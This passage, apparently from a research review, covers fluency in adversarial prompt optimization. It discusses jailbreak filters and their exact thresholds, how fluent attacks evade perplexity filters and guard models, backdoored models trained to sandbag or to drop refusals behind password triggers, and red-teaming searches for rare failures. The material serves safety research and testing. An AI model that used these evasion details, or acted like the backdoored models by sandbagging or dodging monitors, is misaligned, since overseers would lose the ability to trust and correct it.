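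The same pattern appears when an algorithm writes the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests of instructions hidden in emails that Gemini reads. Perplexity scoring worked extremely well against a beam search that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against an attack that produced readable ones.

Two recent comparisons tested perplexity filters alongside *guard models*, language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) attacked Vicuna-7B with a genetic search that recombines 30 fluent sentences. The search had to find prompts that passed whichever defense was in place. The perplexity filter scored windows of 16 tokens and blocked 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-7B and applied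 the defenses only after the attack had finished. One of its attacks was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search on Vicuna-7B | 74% | 72% | 3% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 57% | 32% on inputs, 24% on outputs |

The perplexity filters made almost no difference. The guard models helped considerably because they classify a text by the request it contains rather than by how predictable it is, but how much they helped depended on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attacking model that rewrites its own prompts, the success rate against their guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even though this attack used only a thirtieth of the search budget.

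Like perplexity filters, detectors that read the target model's activations can fail against adaptive attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a simple classifier on activations from a middle layer, and it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well under normal conditions. But it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the search moved their scores into the range of harmless text.

### What deployed systems use

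Perplexity filters are still available in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open library for adding safety checks to language model applications. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains how the library's two perplexity rules work, both of which use a large version of GPT-2.

The prefix and suffix rule scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words and blocks the prompt if either part has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG attack prompts, so the rule catches 49 of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

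The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks it if the result exceeds 89.79. Unlike an ordinary perplexity filter, it targets long prompts that are easy to predict. A prompt of length 2,000 scores 100 and is blocked if its perplexity is 20, but scores 10 and passes if its perplexity is 200. Handwritten jailbreaks are often long and fluent, so the rule catches some that an ordinary filter misses. It catches 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's mixed collection, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%.

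When attacks are rare, a filter with these rates can block more ordinary prompts than attacks. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks. If all of them were GCG strings, the prefix and suffix rule would catch about 98 and wrongly block about 40 ordinary prompts. If they resembled the mixed collection, the length rule would catch about 31 and wrongly block more than 7,400. Blocking on the length rule alone would be hard to justify in most applications.

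NVIDIA warns that both rules are meant only for English and will produce significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the rules as a fast alternative to asking a language model to check each prompt, and one that takes little compute. With the recommended server setup, a check takes about 0.1 seconds on a GPU and 2 seconds on a CPU. If the server fails, the software lets the request through without telling the user, so operators have to monitor the server themselves.

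NVIDIA also offers a detector that doesn't use perplexity. It converts the prompt to an embedding and classifies the embedding with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* describes the detector as ready for commercial use.

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, production systems combine several defenses, typically an input filter and a guard model that checks prompts or responses. Some also monitor the model's activations or intervene while it generates text. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial and open classifiers on inputs and outputs, and found that nearly every jailbreak method they tried could be detected by at least one classifier.

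Output checks are especially relevant to fluent attacks, because a harmless-looking prompt may still produce a recognizably harmful response. When Xin and colleagues used a genetic attack on Mistral-7B, the guard model LlamaGuard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the responses, and 13% of cases passed both checks. The attack couldn't adapt to LlamaGuard in these tests, so the results probably overstate the protection.

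### Combining filters

Adding a second filter helps most when it catches what the other one misses. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attack prompts that get past two filters, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2},$$

where *s*ᵢ is the standard deviation of a filter's results, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0.

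Suppose a perplexity filter and a guard model each miss 30% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 9% of attacks get past both, but with a correlation of 0.6, 21.6% do. If the attacker sends fluent text, the perplexity filter misses almost everything, so detection depends almost entirely on the guard model. This is true even if their failures are nearly independent, as might be expected because they measure very different things.

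The formula also assumes a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who knows about both filters can search for prompts that pass both, so Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that defenders need to attack the assembled system instead of multiplying the results for its parts. Measuring the parts separately also led them to underestimate false alarms. Their seven defenses together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the individual results.

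Jain and colleagues suggest using a perplexity filter to decide which prompts get further checks, or to help identify malicious users, rather than to block prompts outright. A false alarm would then do much less harm, since someone who writes in Finnish or makes a typo would wait slightly longer for an answer instead of being refused. The defender could also use a stricter threshold, the setting that most limited random search on Llama-2.

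## Whether fluency helps to interpret internal features

Researchers who study a model's internal features have no filter to get past, so fluency is useful to them only if it helps people work out what a feature responds to or helps the search find the right input. Most of the evidence comes from searches on SAE latents, and two of the main studies rank GCG and EPO in opposite orders.

### How researchers label SAE latents

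A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. It seems to store more features than the list has entries, so a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list in terms of a much larger set of features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the model's list of activations. The encoder, *W*_enc, computes one number for each latent, and the function *f* sets most of them to zero. The decoder, *W*_dec, has a direction for each latent, and the sum of the active latents' directions should be close to *x*. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B. The SAE turns 5,120 numbers into 131,072 latents, with about 64 active on an average token.

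Latents are unlabeled after training, so researchers usually collect the corpus passages that activate each one most and have a language model describe what the passages share. The website Neuronpedia publishes such passages and descriptions for many models.

The descriptions can be wrong. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia describes a latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description didn't activate it at all. The latent responds to code and documentation for the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia describes another latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Two texts written to fit this narrower description activated it more strongly than any passage Neuronpedia had recorded. *SAGE* (2025) notes that language models often write these descriptions in a single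 pass without testing them, and that the descriptions can fail to capture latents that respond to several patterns.

### What a search found for the "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues argue that a search can reveal things that corpus passages don't. Their main case is the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example". The table shows the relevant parts of some prompts that EPO found.

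| Part of the prompt | Cross-entropy (nats) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "example," after a garbled string | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| "ejemplo", Spanish for "example" | 9.66 | 7.64 |

A corpus scan would easily show that the neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.", but it would be unlikely to find "example f.ie.", which combines the two. Thompson and colleagues think this prompt triggers separate parts of the model that detect "example" and "i.e.". If so, researchers can learn something from it about how the neuron works that they could not learn from passages containing only one of the phrases.

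Some of the odd prompts are fairly fluent by cross-entropy. The prompt containing "Exsample" scores close to the average for the Pile, because its other tokens are predictable enough to offset the misspelling. But four of the seven prompts, including the Spanish one and the strongest one, are above 6 nats, so a researcher who looked only at prompts below 6 nats would have missed them.

A high activation doesn't guarantee a clear interpretation either. EPO found prompts that activated a neuron in layer 3 more strongly than any corpus passage did, the highest of which reached 4.6. The neuron responded to words such as "nodal" and "modules", to list numbers such as "1:", and to "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common. More fluent prompts would probably not have helped, since the neuron may have no single meaning. SAE latents are better targets because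 training pushes each one toward a single meaning.

### ContextBench and its two variants of EPO

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to measure elicitation strength and fluency together. They chose 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The published win rates cover only the 102 Gemma latents. Each search ran for 150 iterations on 36-token prompts, from three different starting texts.

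The comparison uses each method's strongest prompt between 3 and 9 nats. EPO had a 92.4% win rate against GCG and beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of latents, even though GPT-4o had Neuronpedia's description and the top corpus passages. For one latent, the description misled GPT-4o, while EPO's prompts showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". For another, the corpus passages suggested that the latent responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

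Graham and colleagues also developed two variants of EPO that let another model change several tokens at once. In *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 iterations and writes new ones. Some paraphrase the strongest prompts, while others test different guesses about the pattern that activates the latent. EPO then continues from the new prompts. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from the ranked prompts.

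Every 15 iterations, *EPO-Inpainting* freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and freezes each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, then rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt.

| Method | Beats EPO | Beats GCG | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
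| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% |

The evidence that the variants improve on EPO is modest. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 66% for EPO-Assist and 51% to 70% for EPO-Inpainting. The variants increased activations most on latents that respond to many different words, perhaps because a language model can easily supply related words. An EPO iteration takes about a second, and rewriting with LLaDA adds only half a second every 15 iterations.

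In the benchmark's other main task, the search may rewrite one sentence of a short story to change the word that the model predicts at the end. In a story about a hiker who reaches the summit, EPO changed the sentence about preparation to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant".

None of GCG's sentences fell between 3 and 9 nats. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of stories, but GPT-4o beat EPO-Assist on 83.3%. GPT-4o was given the target word, unlike the GPT-4o helper in EPO-Assist. When the researcher knows what the target means, asking a capable model to write the text seems to work better than a gradient search. The search is more useful for latents, whose meaning the researcher wants to find out.

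In the story task, a method can also produce the target output in an unintended way. To make a politician's healthcare plan "rash", EPO wrote a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which suggests the skin condition instead. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in 8 cases, and EPO-Assist did so in 2. This fits the suggestion by Cardoso and colleagues that fluency matters more for outputs than for internal features, but the sample is small.

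### Why the two studies disagree

In the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues, which ignored fluency, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of 486 latents.

A different scoring rule could produce this reversal by itself. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran both searches on Qwen3.6-27B, each with about 76,500 candidates per target. GCG was slightly ahead on the score that the searches optimized, and the two were level after a correction for what all the model's activations have in common. But GCG's strings averaged 13.22 nats per token, compared with 4.91 for EPO's. The two methods roughly tie on strength alone, but counting only text between 3 and 9 nats would probably exclude most of GCG's strings and make EPO look far better.

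Graham and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in EPO-Assist. The average improvement in logit difference fell from 2.18 to 1.71, but the text became more fluent. Among sentences between 3 and 9 nats, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

The rule also affects which latents the comparison includes. GCG produced a prompt in the accepted range for only 80 of the 102 Gemma latents. The published percentages match 73 wins for EPO, 5 for GCG and one tie, a total of 79 latents, so they seem to exclude any latent for which either method had no acceptable prompt.

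The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because EPO's average activation in that study was also higher without the fluency limits. The counts below support the earlier suggestion that the number of prompts matters too. The figures for Graham and colleagues are the published totals divided by the 102 latents.

| Comparison | GCG prompts per latent | EPO prompts per latent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
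| Graham and colleagues, highest activation in the prompt | 3 | about 8 | EPO, on 92.4% |
| Graham and colleagues, mean activation over the prompt | about 23 | about 12 | GCG, on 68.4% |
| Cardoso and colleagues | 6, optimized separately | 6, from a shared pool | GCG, on 63.2% |

In the middle row, GCG wins even though the experiment comes from the same benchmark and also counts only text between 3 and 9 nats. GCG had about twice as many prompts as EPO in that experiment, and fewer than half as many in the other. The change of objective may also have helped GCG. Repeating a trigger word raises the mean activation and lowers the cross-entropy, so a search could reach the accepted range without a fluency penalty. Graham and colleagues found a cluster of GCG prompts with low cross-entropy and high mean activation.

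In the study by Cardoso and colleagues, EPO's six slots had penalty weights from 0.1 to 15, so most of them optimized for something the comparison didn't measure. The prompts also had about 10 tokens instead of 36, and the searches ran for 50 iterations instead of 150. Neither win rate isolates the effect of a fluency penalty.

### How ADAPT uses fluency

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, begins its beam search from 5,000 single tokens. It then uses the best texts as starting prompts for the main search.

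Each iteration of the main search then uses either GCG's gradient-based swaps or swaps based on the model's predictions, with equal probability. The prompts belong to three groups that don't exchange members. Each group keeps two places for its best prompts, and the remaining places go to the candidates from any group that improve most on their group's previous best. This prevents a very successful group from taking over the whole population, as a single good prompt often does in EPO.

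The weight on the fluency penalty starts near zero and rises along the S-shaped curve described earlier. Suppose, with made-up settings, that the weight reaches half its maximum of 3 at iteration 15, the steepness is 0.5, and the penalty applies only when cross-entropy is above 5 nats. Prompt A has an activation of 40 and a cross-entropy of 7 nats. Prompt B has an activation of 36 and a cross-entropy of 4.8 nats, so it receives no penalty.

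| Iteration | Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 39.96 | 36 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 37.0 | 36 |
| 25 | 2.98 | 34.0 | 36 |

The search ranks A above B for most of the run and B above A at the end. If both survive, ADAPT still returns A because it picks the surviving prompt with the highest raw activation. The penalty therefore affects which prompts survive, but not the final choice among them.

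ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two latents on the same token. Adding the two activations would let the search ignore one latent, so Cardoso and colleagues maximize

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10},$$

where *a* and *b* are the two activations. Two activations of 10 give a score of 10,240, while activations of 20 and 0 give only 20. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The rest of the prompt is mostly disfluent, but it is easy to see how those two words fit both latents.

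### Whether people understood the fluent prompts better

Fluency penalties of 0.3 to 9 only lowered the activations GCG reached, but a penalty might still make the results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested this with human raters.

Three raters, including one of ADAPT's developers, rated prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw prompts from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT, in random order. A rating of 1 meant the prompt had no discernible pattern, a 3 meant the pattern made sense only to someone who already knew it, and a 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the corpus passages. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

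The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. It seemed to make them slightly less spread out without raising them. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than the others, so the test was sensitive enough to detect an improvement of that size.

For plain GCG, a prompt's rating had a correlation of 0.645 with its activation relative to the corpus maximum. Prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were mostly interpretable, even though the search had no fluency constraint. In experiments on images, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognizability, possibly because text searches fail more often. A failed search gives a prompt with low activation and without the right pattern, so failures would produce a correlation even if higher activation didn't make successful prompts clearer. Choosing 10 of the 60 latents because their prompts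 had exceeded the corpus maximum may also have strengthened the correlation.

The finding about the penalty is limited to one small model and prompts of 10 tokens, which leave little room for a natural sentence. The other 50 latents came from Gemma's later layers, where activations tend to be large. If a latent can reach 100, a penalty with a weight of 1 subtracts only 5 points for 5 extra nats, so it may barely have changed how fluent the prompts were. The raters didn't judge prompts made with stronger penalties.

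The raters also saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus passages before judging the prompts, so they were recognizing a pattern they already knew. A few relevant words in a garbled string may be enough for that. Natural context might help more when a researcher has an unlabeled feature and must discover the pattern.

ADAPT's higher ratings don't show that fluency is unnecessary, either. ADAPT reached higher activations than plain GCG, but it also started from text to which the model assigned high probability, took half its swaps from the model's predictions, and applied a penalty late in the search. A version without the penalty would have shown whether the penalty contributed to the ratings.

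### Strong and fluent examples can still be too narrow

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoided choosing a fluency weight by training a model to write texts that activate a given direction. They first trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on directions paired with texts that activate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the copy for texts whose activations in the original model point in the target direction. The reward includes a small penalty for length but none for disfluency.

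The texts still read naturally. An independent model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned them slightly higher probability than the real passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce. This fluency probably comes from the copy's original training and the real texts it learned from. De Schamphelaere and colleagues haven't tested whether the texts would stay fluent if they optimized the reward much further.

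The experiment also gives more evidence that searches are bad at finding fluent solutions even when they exist. The targets were activations from real documents, so each source passage would score a perfect 1. On 64 targets, GCG averaged 0.39 and EPO 0.40, while the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens averaged about 0.56. The best of eight texts from the trained writer averaged 0.81. The searches had optimized a slightly different score, which may account for a little of the gap. As with the "evil twins", a trade-off between fluency and strength in GCG or EPO is weak evidence about whether natural text can activate the feature.

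De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether these texts help interpret SAE latents. For each of 512 latents, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a description from 16 examples and used it to judge which new corpus passages would activate the latent.

| Source of the examples | Activating passages identified | Other passages rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| Trained writer | 38% | 99% | 68% |

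The descriptions based on generated texts were accurate but too narrow. Those texts were less varied than corpus passages, and choosing a more varied 16 of the 64 raised the average only to 69%. The test favors corpus examples because the passages to be judged also come from a corpus. Correctly mentioning a rare misspelling, for example, would add little to a description's score.

Generated texts were much more useful than corpus passages for identifying steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts and picked the vector's concept from ten options. Across 334 concepts, it was right 95.8% of the time with generated texts and 61.4% with corpus passages. Both kinds of text are natural, so fluency can't explain the difference. The corpus probably contained few passages that strongly matched these directions,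 whereas it has plenty for most SAE latents.

### Fluency against activation alone

These results favor prioritizing elicitation strength over fluency when searching for what a feature responds to. Researchers learn little from a fluent prompt that barely activates the feature, and the only direct test with human raters found no benefit from a mild fluency penalty. A strict constraint would also have excluded some of the "example" neuron's most informative triggers. Corpus passages can show the ordinary uses that the strongest prompts leave out.

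The prompt also doesn't have to be the final explanation. A researcher can guess the pattern from a garbled prompt, write natural sentences that contain it, and check whether they activate the feature. *SAGE* uses an agent that repeatedly tests and revises its guesses this way. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that can test every token in the vocabulary after only the word "The", so it can find a trigger word without any fluent context.

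The case for fluency is stronger for features that depend on a whole passage. A single token can show that a latent responds to "Hates", but not that the word has to be in a film title. For a latent that responds to fictional text or a joyful mood, a garbled prompt may contain suitable words without showing what connects them. EPO-Inpainting seems well suited to such latents because it keeps the tokens that activate the latent and rewrites the text around them. The human ratings don't separate these latents from those that respond to single words, so the average could hide a benefit for one kind.

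## Whether fluent inputs are realistic inputs

An input's fluency is limited evidence of whether users will ever encounter the failure it elicits. Fluency is easy to confuse with plausibility and frequency. A text is *fluent* if a scoring model assigns it high probability, *plausible* if a person might write it, and *frequent* if it will occur often in use.

| Input | Fluent | Plausible | Frequent |
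|---|---|---|---|
| The "animaux" prompt that elicits "dog" | yes | no | no |
| "This film is goodd" | no | yes | not in these words, though typos are common |
| A clear question about one person's unusual tax problem | yes | yes | no |
| A one-word greeting | often not | yes | yes |

The mismatch between fluency and realism is worse for text that models read while working as agents. Logs, web pages and program output can be very common in use and still get low fluency scores from a scoring model.

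### How rarely any one prompt occurs

The 12-token slices of the Pile averaged 3.7 nats per token. A particular 12-token prompt with that cross-entropy has a probability of

$$e^{-12 \times 3.7} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20}.$$

Suppose a service receives a billion 12-token prompts a day, and users write them with the probabilities that the scoring model assigns. This exact prompt would then arrive about once every 50 million years. The same goes for almost any ordinary sentence of that length, so the figure doesn't make a failure unimportant. It does mean that testers have to count more than one wording. The chance that a random query leads to a failure is

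$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,p(\text{failure} \mid x),$$

where *P*_use(*x*) is the probability that a user sends the prompt *x*. A single prompt adds almost nothing to this sum even if it works every time. For the failure to occur once in a billion queries, about 20 billion prompts as probable as this one would have to trigger it.

That requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because seven interchangeable choices at each of 12 positions give about 14 billion prompts. A tester can easily check whether the effect survives rewording by paraphrasing the prompt in several ways and running the model again. The results are probably a better guide to how often the failure will occur than the prompt's cross-entropy is.

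The calculation applies only to people who write their own prompts. An attacker can copy one improbable string and send it a million times.

### Looking for bad contexts

Suppose a coding agent behaves well in every test but would insert a security flaw into its code in some other situation. Testers would like to find that situation before it arises. Graham and colleagues call inputs that trigger such behavior "bad contexts" and built part of ContextBench around the search for them. Anyone can check a candidate by running the model on it and reading the output, but finding one probably requires access to the model's internals. Testers could use the same kind of search to look for inputs that make a monitoring model overlook an attack by the model it monitors.

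The main objection is that enough optimization can force almost any output from almost any model, so a search that finds a text leading to bad behavior may have created the problem instead of uncovering it. Perhaps no model would count as safe if safety required that no such text exist.

Defenders of the aim accept much of this, but argue that it still makes sense to ask whether a model would misbehave of its own accord, on inputs that no adversary had chosen. On this view, such an input would be a real finding, unlike a jailbreak. But the two are hard to distinguish. Looking only at the output isn't enough, because a jailbreak could also set off a long series of harmful actions. Restricting the search to inputs with low perplexity would exclude most gibberish, but not fluent jailbreaks.

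### Recovering a known trigger

In ordinary testing, nobody knows which bad contexts a search has missed. Graham and colleagues avoided this problem by using *backdoored* models, which researchers train to behave abnormally when a particular trigger is present. The search starts with only the behavior and has to recover the trigger.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Password | "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", each in its own model | wrong answers to science questions |
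| Auditing | a system log suggesting that someone is auditing the model | wrong answers to science questions |
| Temporal | news headlines from 2023 | a fixed hostile phrase |
| Bypass | passwords of 5 to 11 tokens | compliance with requests it would otherwise refuse |

Giving wrong answers on purpose is called *sandbagging*. For the sandbagging models, EPO and GCG searched for text that raised the logits of incorrect answers.

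EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered any of the longer passwords. Graham and colleagues scored about 50 prefixes per method, so the gap is only one or two successes and is weak evidence that the fluency penalty helped.

The failure on longer passwords is more informative. A search that swaps one token at a time gets no feedback when it finds only half of "blooming flower", as with a feature that responds only to a two-word phrase. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 65 billion ordered pairs, far more than a search can test. A fluency penalty rules out most of those pairs but doesn't supply the missing feedback.

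A learned prior might do better when the password is a natural phrase. If each of three tokens has a surprisal of 3.7 nats, a language model writes that phrase at a given position about once in 66,000 attempts, compared with once in 17 quadrillion for random tokens. Graham and colleagues didn't test this, and a learned prior wouldn't help with a meaningless password.

For the auditing model, GPT-4o saw three real triggers and one optimized prefix in each of ten randomized trials and had to pick the odd one out. EPO's prefixes scored 0% for similarity. Many prefixes can make this model sandbag, but a prefix that reads like an audit log needs several words that fit together. On the temporal model, EPO scored 1.1 out of 10 for producing plausible recent headlines, and GCG scored zero. EPO's text mentioned suitable topics, including the war in Ukraine, and sometimes a single word was enough to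 trigger the behavior. EPO also found words that weren't in the training headlines, such as "Omicron", so the backdoor had generalized beyond its examples.

With the bypass models, EPO sometimes elicited the target behavior without the password, for instance by switching to a different question or task. This is an example of the objection about forced outputs, because the inputs it found satisfied the objective but revealed nothing about the backdoor.

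### Changing the target instead of the fluency term

Graham and colleagues suspected that an output logit was too indirect a target. They tested this on the auditing model with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations *h* and computes

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b.$$

Training on labeled examples sets the direction *w* and the offset *b* so that the score is high when the trigger is present and low when it isn't. Running EPO again with the probe's direction as the target produced inputs that were much closer to real triggers and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 0%, which measured resemblance to the trigger rather than how often the behavior appeared.

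Still, the experiment suggests that the objective was the main obstacle. EPO had a fluency term in both cases but maximized a different quantity in each. Many kinds of confusing text can raise the logit of a wrong answer. A probe instead responds to the model's internal representation of an audit, which can grow stronger with each suitable word, so the search gets useful feedback before it finds the whole trigger.

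An auditor could rarely build this probe, because training it requires examples of the trigger they are trying to find. They could more realistically start from a guess about the trigger. For example, if they suspect that a model behaves differently under evaluation, they could train a probe on ordinary texts about evaluations, or look for an SAE latent that responds to them, and search for inputs that activate the probe or latent. They would then need to test separately whether those inputs change the model's behavior.

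### Searching over kinds of query

The rarity of individual prompts is a reason to search for a whole family of prompts at once. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this by searching over *categories*, short descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, while prompts from optimizers, including Li and colleagues' investigator agents, are too specific to recur.

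They first collected 1.4 million public user queries, keeping only the opening message of each conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described ten attributes of each query, such as its tone, topic or format, and they used subsets of one to four attributes as categories. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs of queries and categories. One generates categories about as often as they occur in the data, and the other writes queries that fit a given category.

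To score a category *c*, the program writes *k* = 16 queries, gets the target model's response to each, and averages the scores from a third model:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i).$$

Here *r* measures how badly the response *y* to the query *x* violates a chosen principle, such as that an assistant should not be sexist. The 12 principles all came from a published constitution for Claude, and each had its own scoring model.

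Two algorithms search for high-scoring categories. *Category-Level RL* (CRL) trains the category generator with reinforcement learning and leaves the query writer unchanged. The optimizer therefore controls what the queries are about but not their exact words, which keeps them varied and natural without a fluency penalty. *Query-Category Iteration* (QCI) keeps the five queries that produced the worst responses so far and has Claude describe what they share. It then drops some of the attributes in that description, samples new queries from the resulting broader categories, and repeats. It also adds random categories at every step so that the search doesn't converge too early.

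Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model. The baseline used the same number of queries on random categories, which Rahn and colleagues liken to simulating a deployment. The table gives the average score of the best category found, over three runs, for two of the four models in the main comparison. Higher scores mean worse violations, and scores can be compared only within the same principle.

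| Target model and principle | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

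Both algorithms beat random sampling in every case. QCI needed fewer queries to find good categories, though CRL usually ended slightly ahead.

These scores don't require the queries to be innocent, and many of the worst categories looked like jailbreak attempts. Rahn and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge how openly a query asks for bad behavior. In a second set of searches, they gave the lowest possible score to any query that asked too openly.

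The filtered searches found some odd failures. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, it often predicted that AI would rule humanity. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 responded with memories of a childhood in China. Rahn and colleagues suspect that the models learned accidental links between language, format and content from training on separate datasets. A search for one optimal prompt could find such a failure but would have trouble identifying which attributes mattered.

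A high score doesn't show that a category is common, and each added attribute makes it rarer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of queries are in Chinese, 1% ask for a timeline and 0.1% concern the distant future. If these attributes were independent, one query in a million would have all three. A service that receives a billion queries a day would still get 1,000 of them, so even a narrow category can matter much more than any single prompt.

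The queries themselves may also be unrealistic, because a model wrote them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants and found that the simulated users behaved differently. They studied longer conversations with agents, which leave more room to diverge than an opening message does. Training the query writer on real queries should also help, but it learns mainly from people whose conversations ended up in public datasets.

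### Estimating how often a behavior occurs

A prompt may cause a failure once in 10,000 responses. A tester who samples 100 responses has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, so sampling usually won't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* to deal with this. According to the lab's description on *3b1b Talent*, a careers page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, it is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses match a plain-language description.

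According to Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, the method samples from a separate *proposal model*, which gives the search a smoother reward. The usual mathematics behind such a bound is as follows. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the target model's probability of the response *y*, *q*(*y*) the proposal model's probability, and *s*(*y*) a judge's score between 0 and 1. Then

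$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[s(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log s(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\right].$$

The left side is the logarithm of the average score of the target model's own responses. The right side needs only responses from the proposal model, which can produce the behavior every time. The target model then computes its own probability of generating each one.

Suppose only two responses count as the behavior. The target model gives one with probability 9 in 100,000 and the other with probability 1 in 100,000, so the true rate is 10 in 100,000. If the proposal model writes each half the time and the judge gives both a score of 1, the bound is 6 in 100,000. The bound would equal the true rate if the proposal model wrote the first response nine times as often as the second. A high bound is therefore evidence that the prompt is risky. A low bound can mean either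 that the behavior is rare or that the proposal model is a poor match.

The bound also changes gradually, so it can show that a prompt has raised the rate from one in a billion to one in a million, even though ordinary sampling would find no failures at either rate. Transluce used this reward to train agents that write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The agents found previously unreported behaviors, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

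A propensity bound concerns *p*(failure | *x*) in the sum above and leaves *P*_use(*x*) unknown. Schwettmann also notes that these searches don't establish how likely the situations are in the real world. Measuring that likelihood takes real user data or a good simulation of users.

Some methods begin with the queries instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the problem that a model can pass a small test and still fail somewhere among billions of requests. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behavior, and use the largest values to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The forecast depends on past queries resembling future ones. The paper presents optimization as another natural way to find rare failures, with different assumptions, and suggests weighing the two approaches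 against each other.

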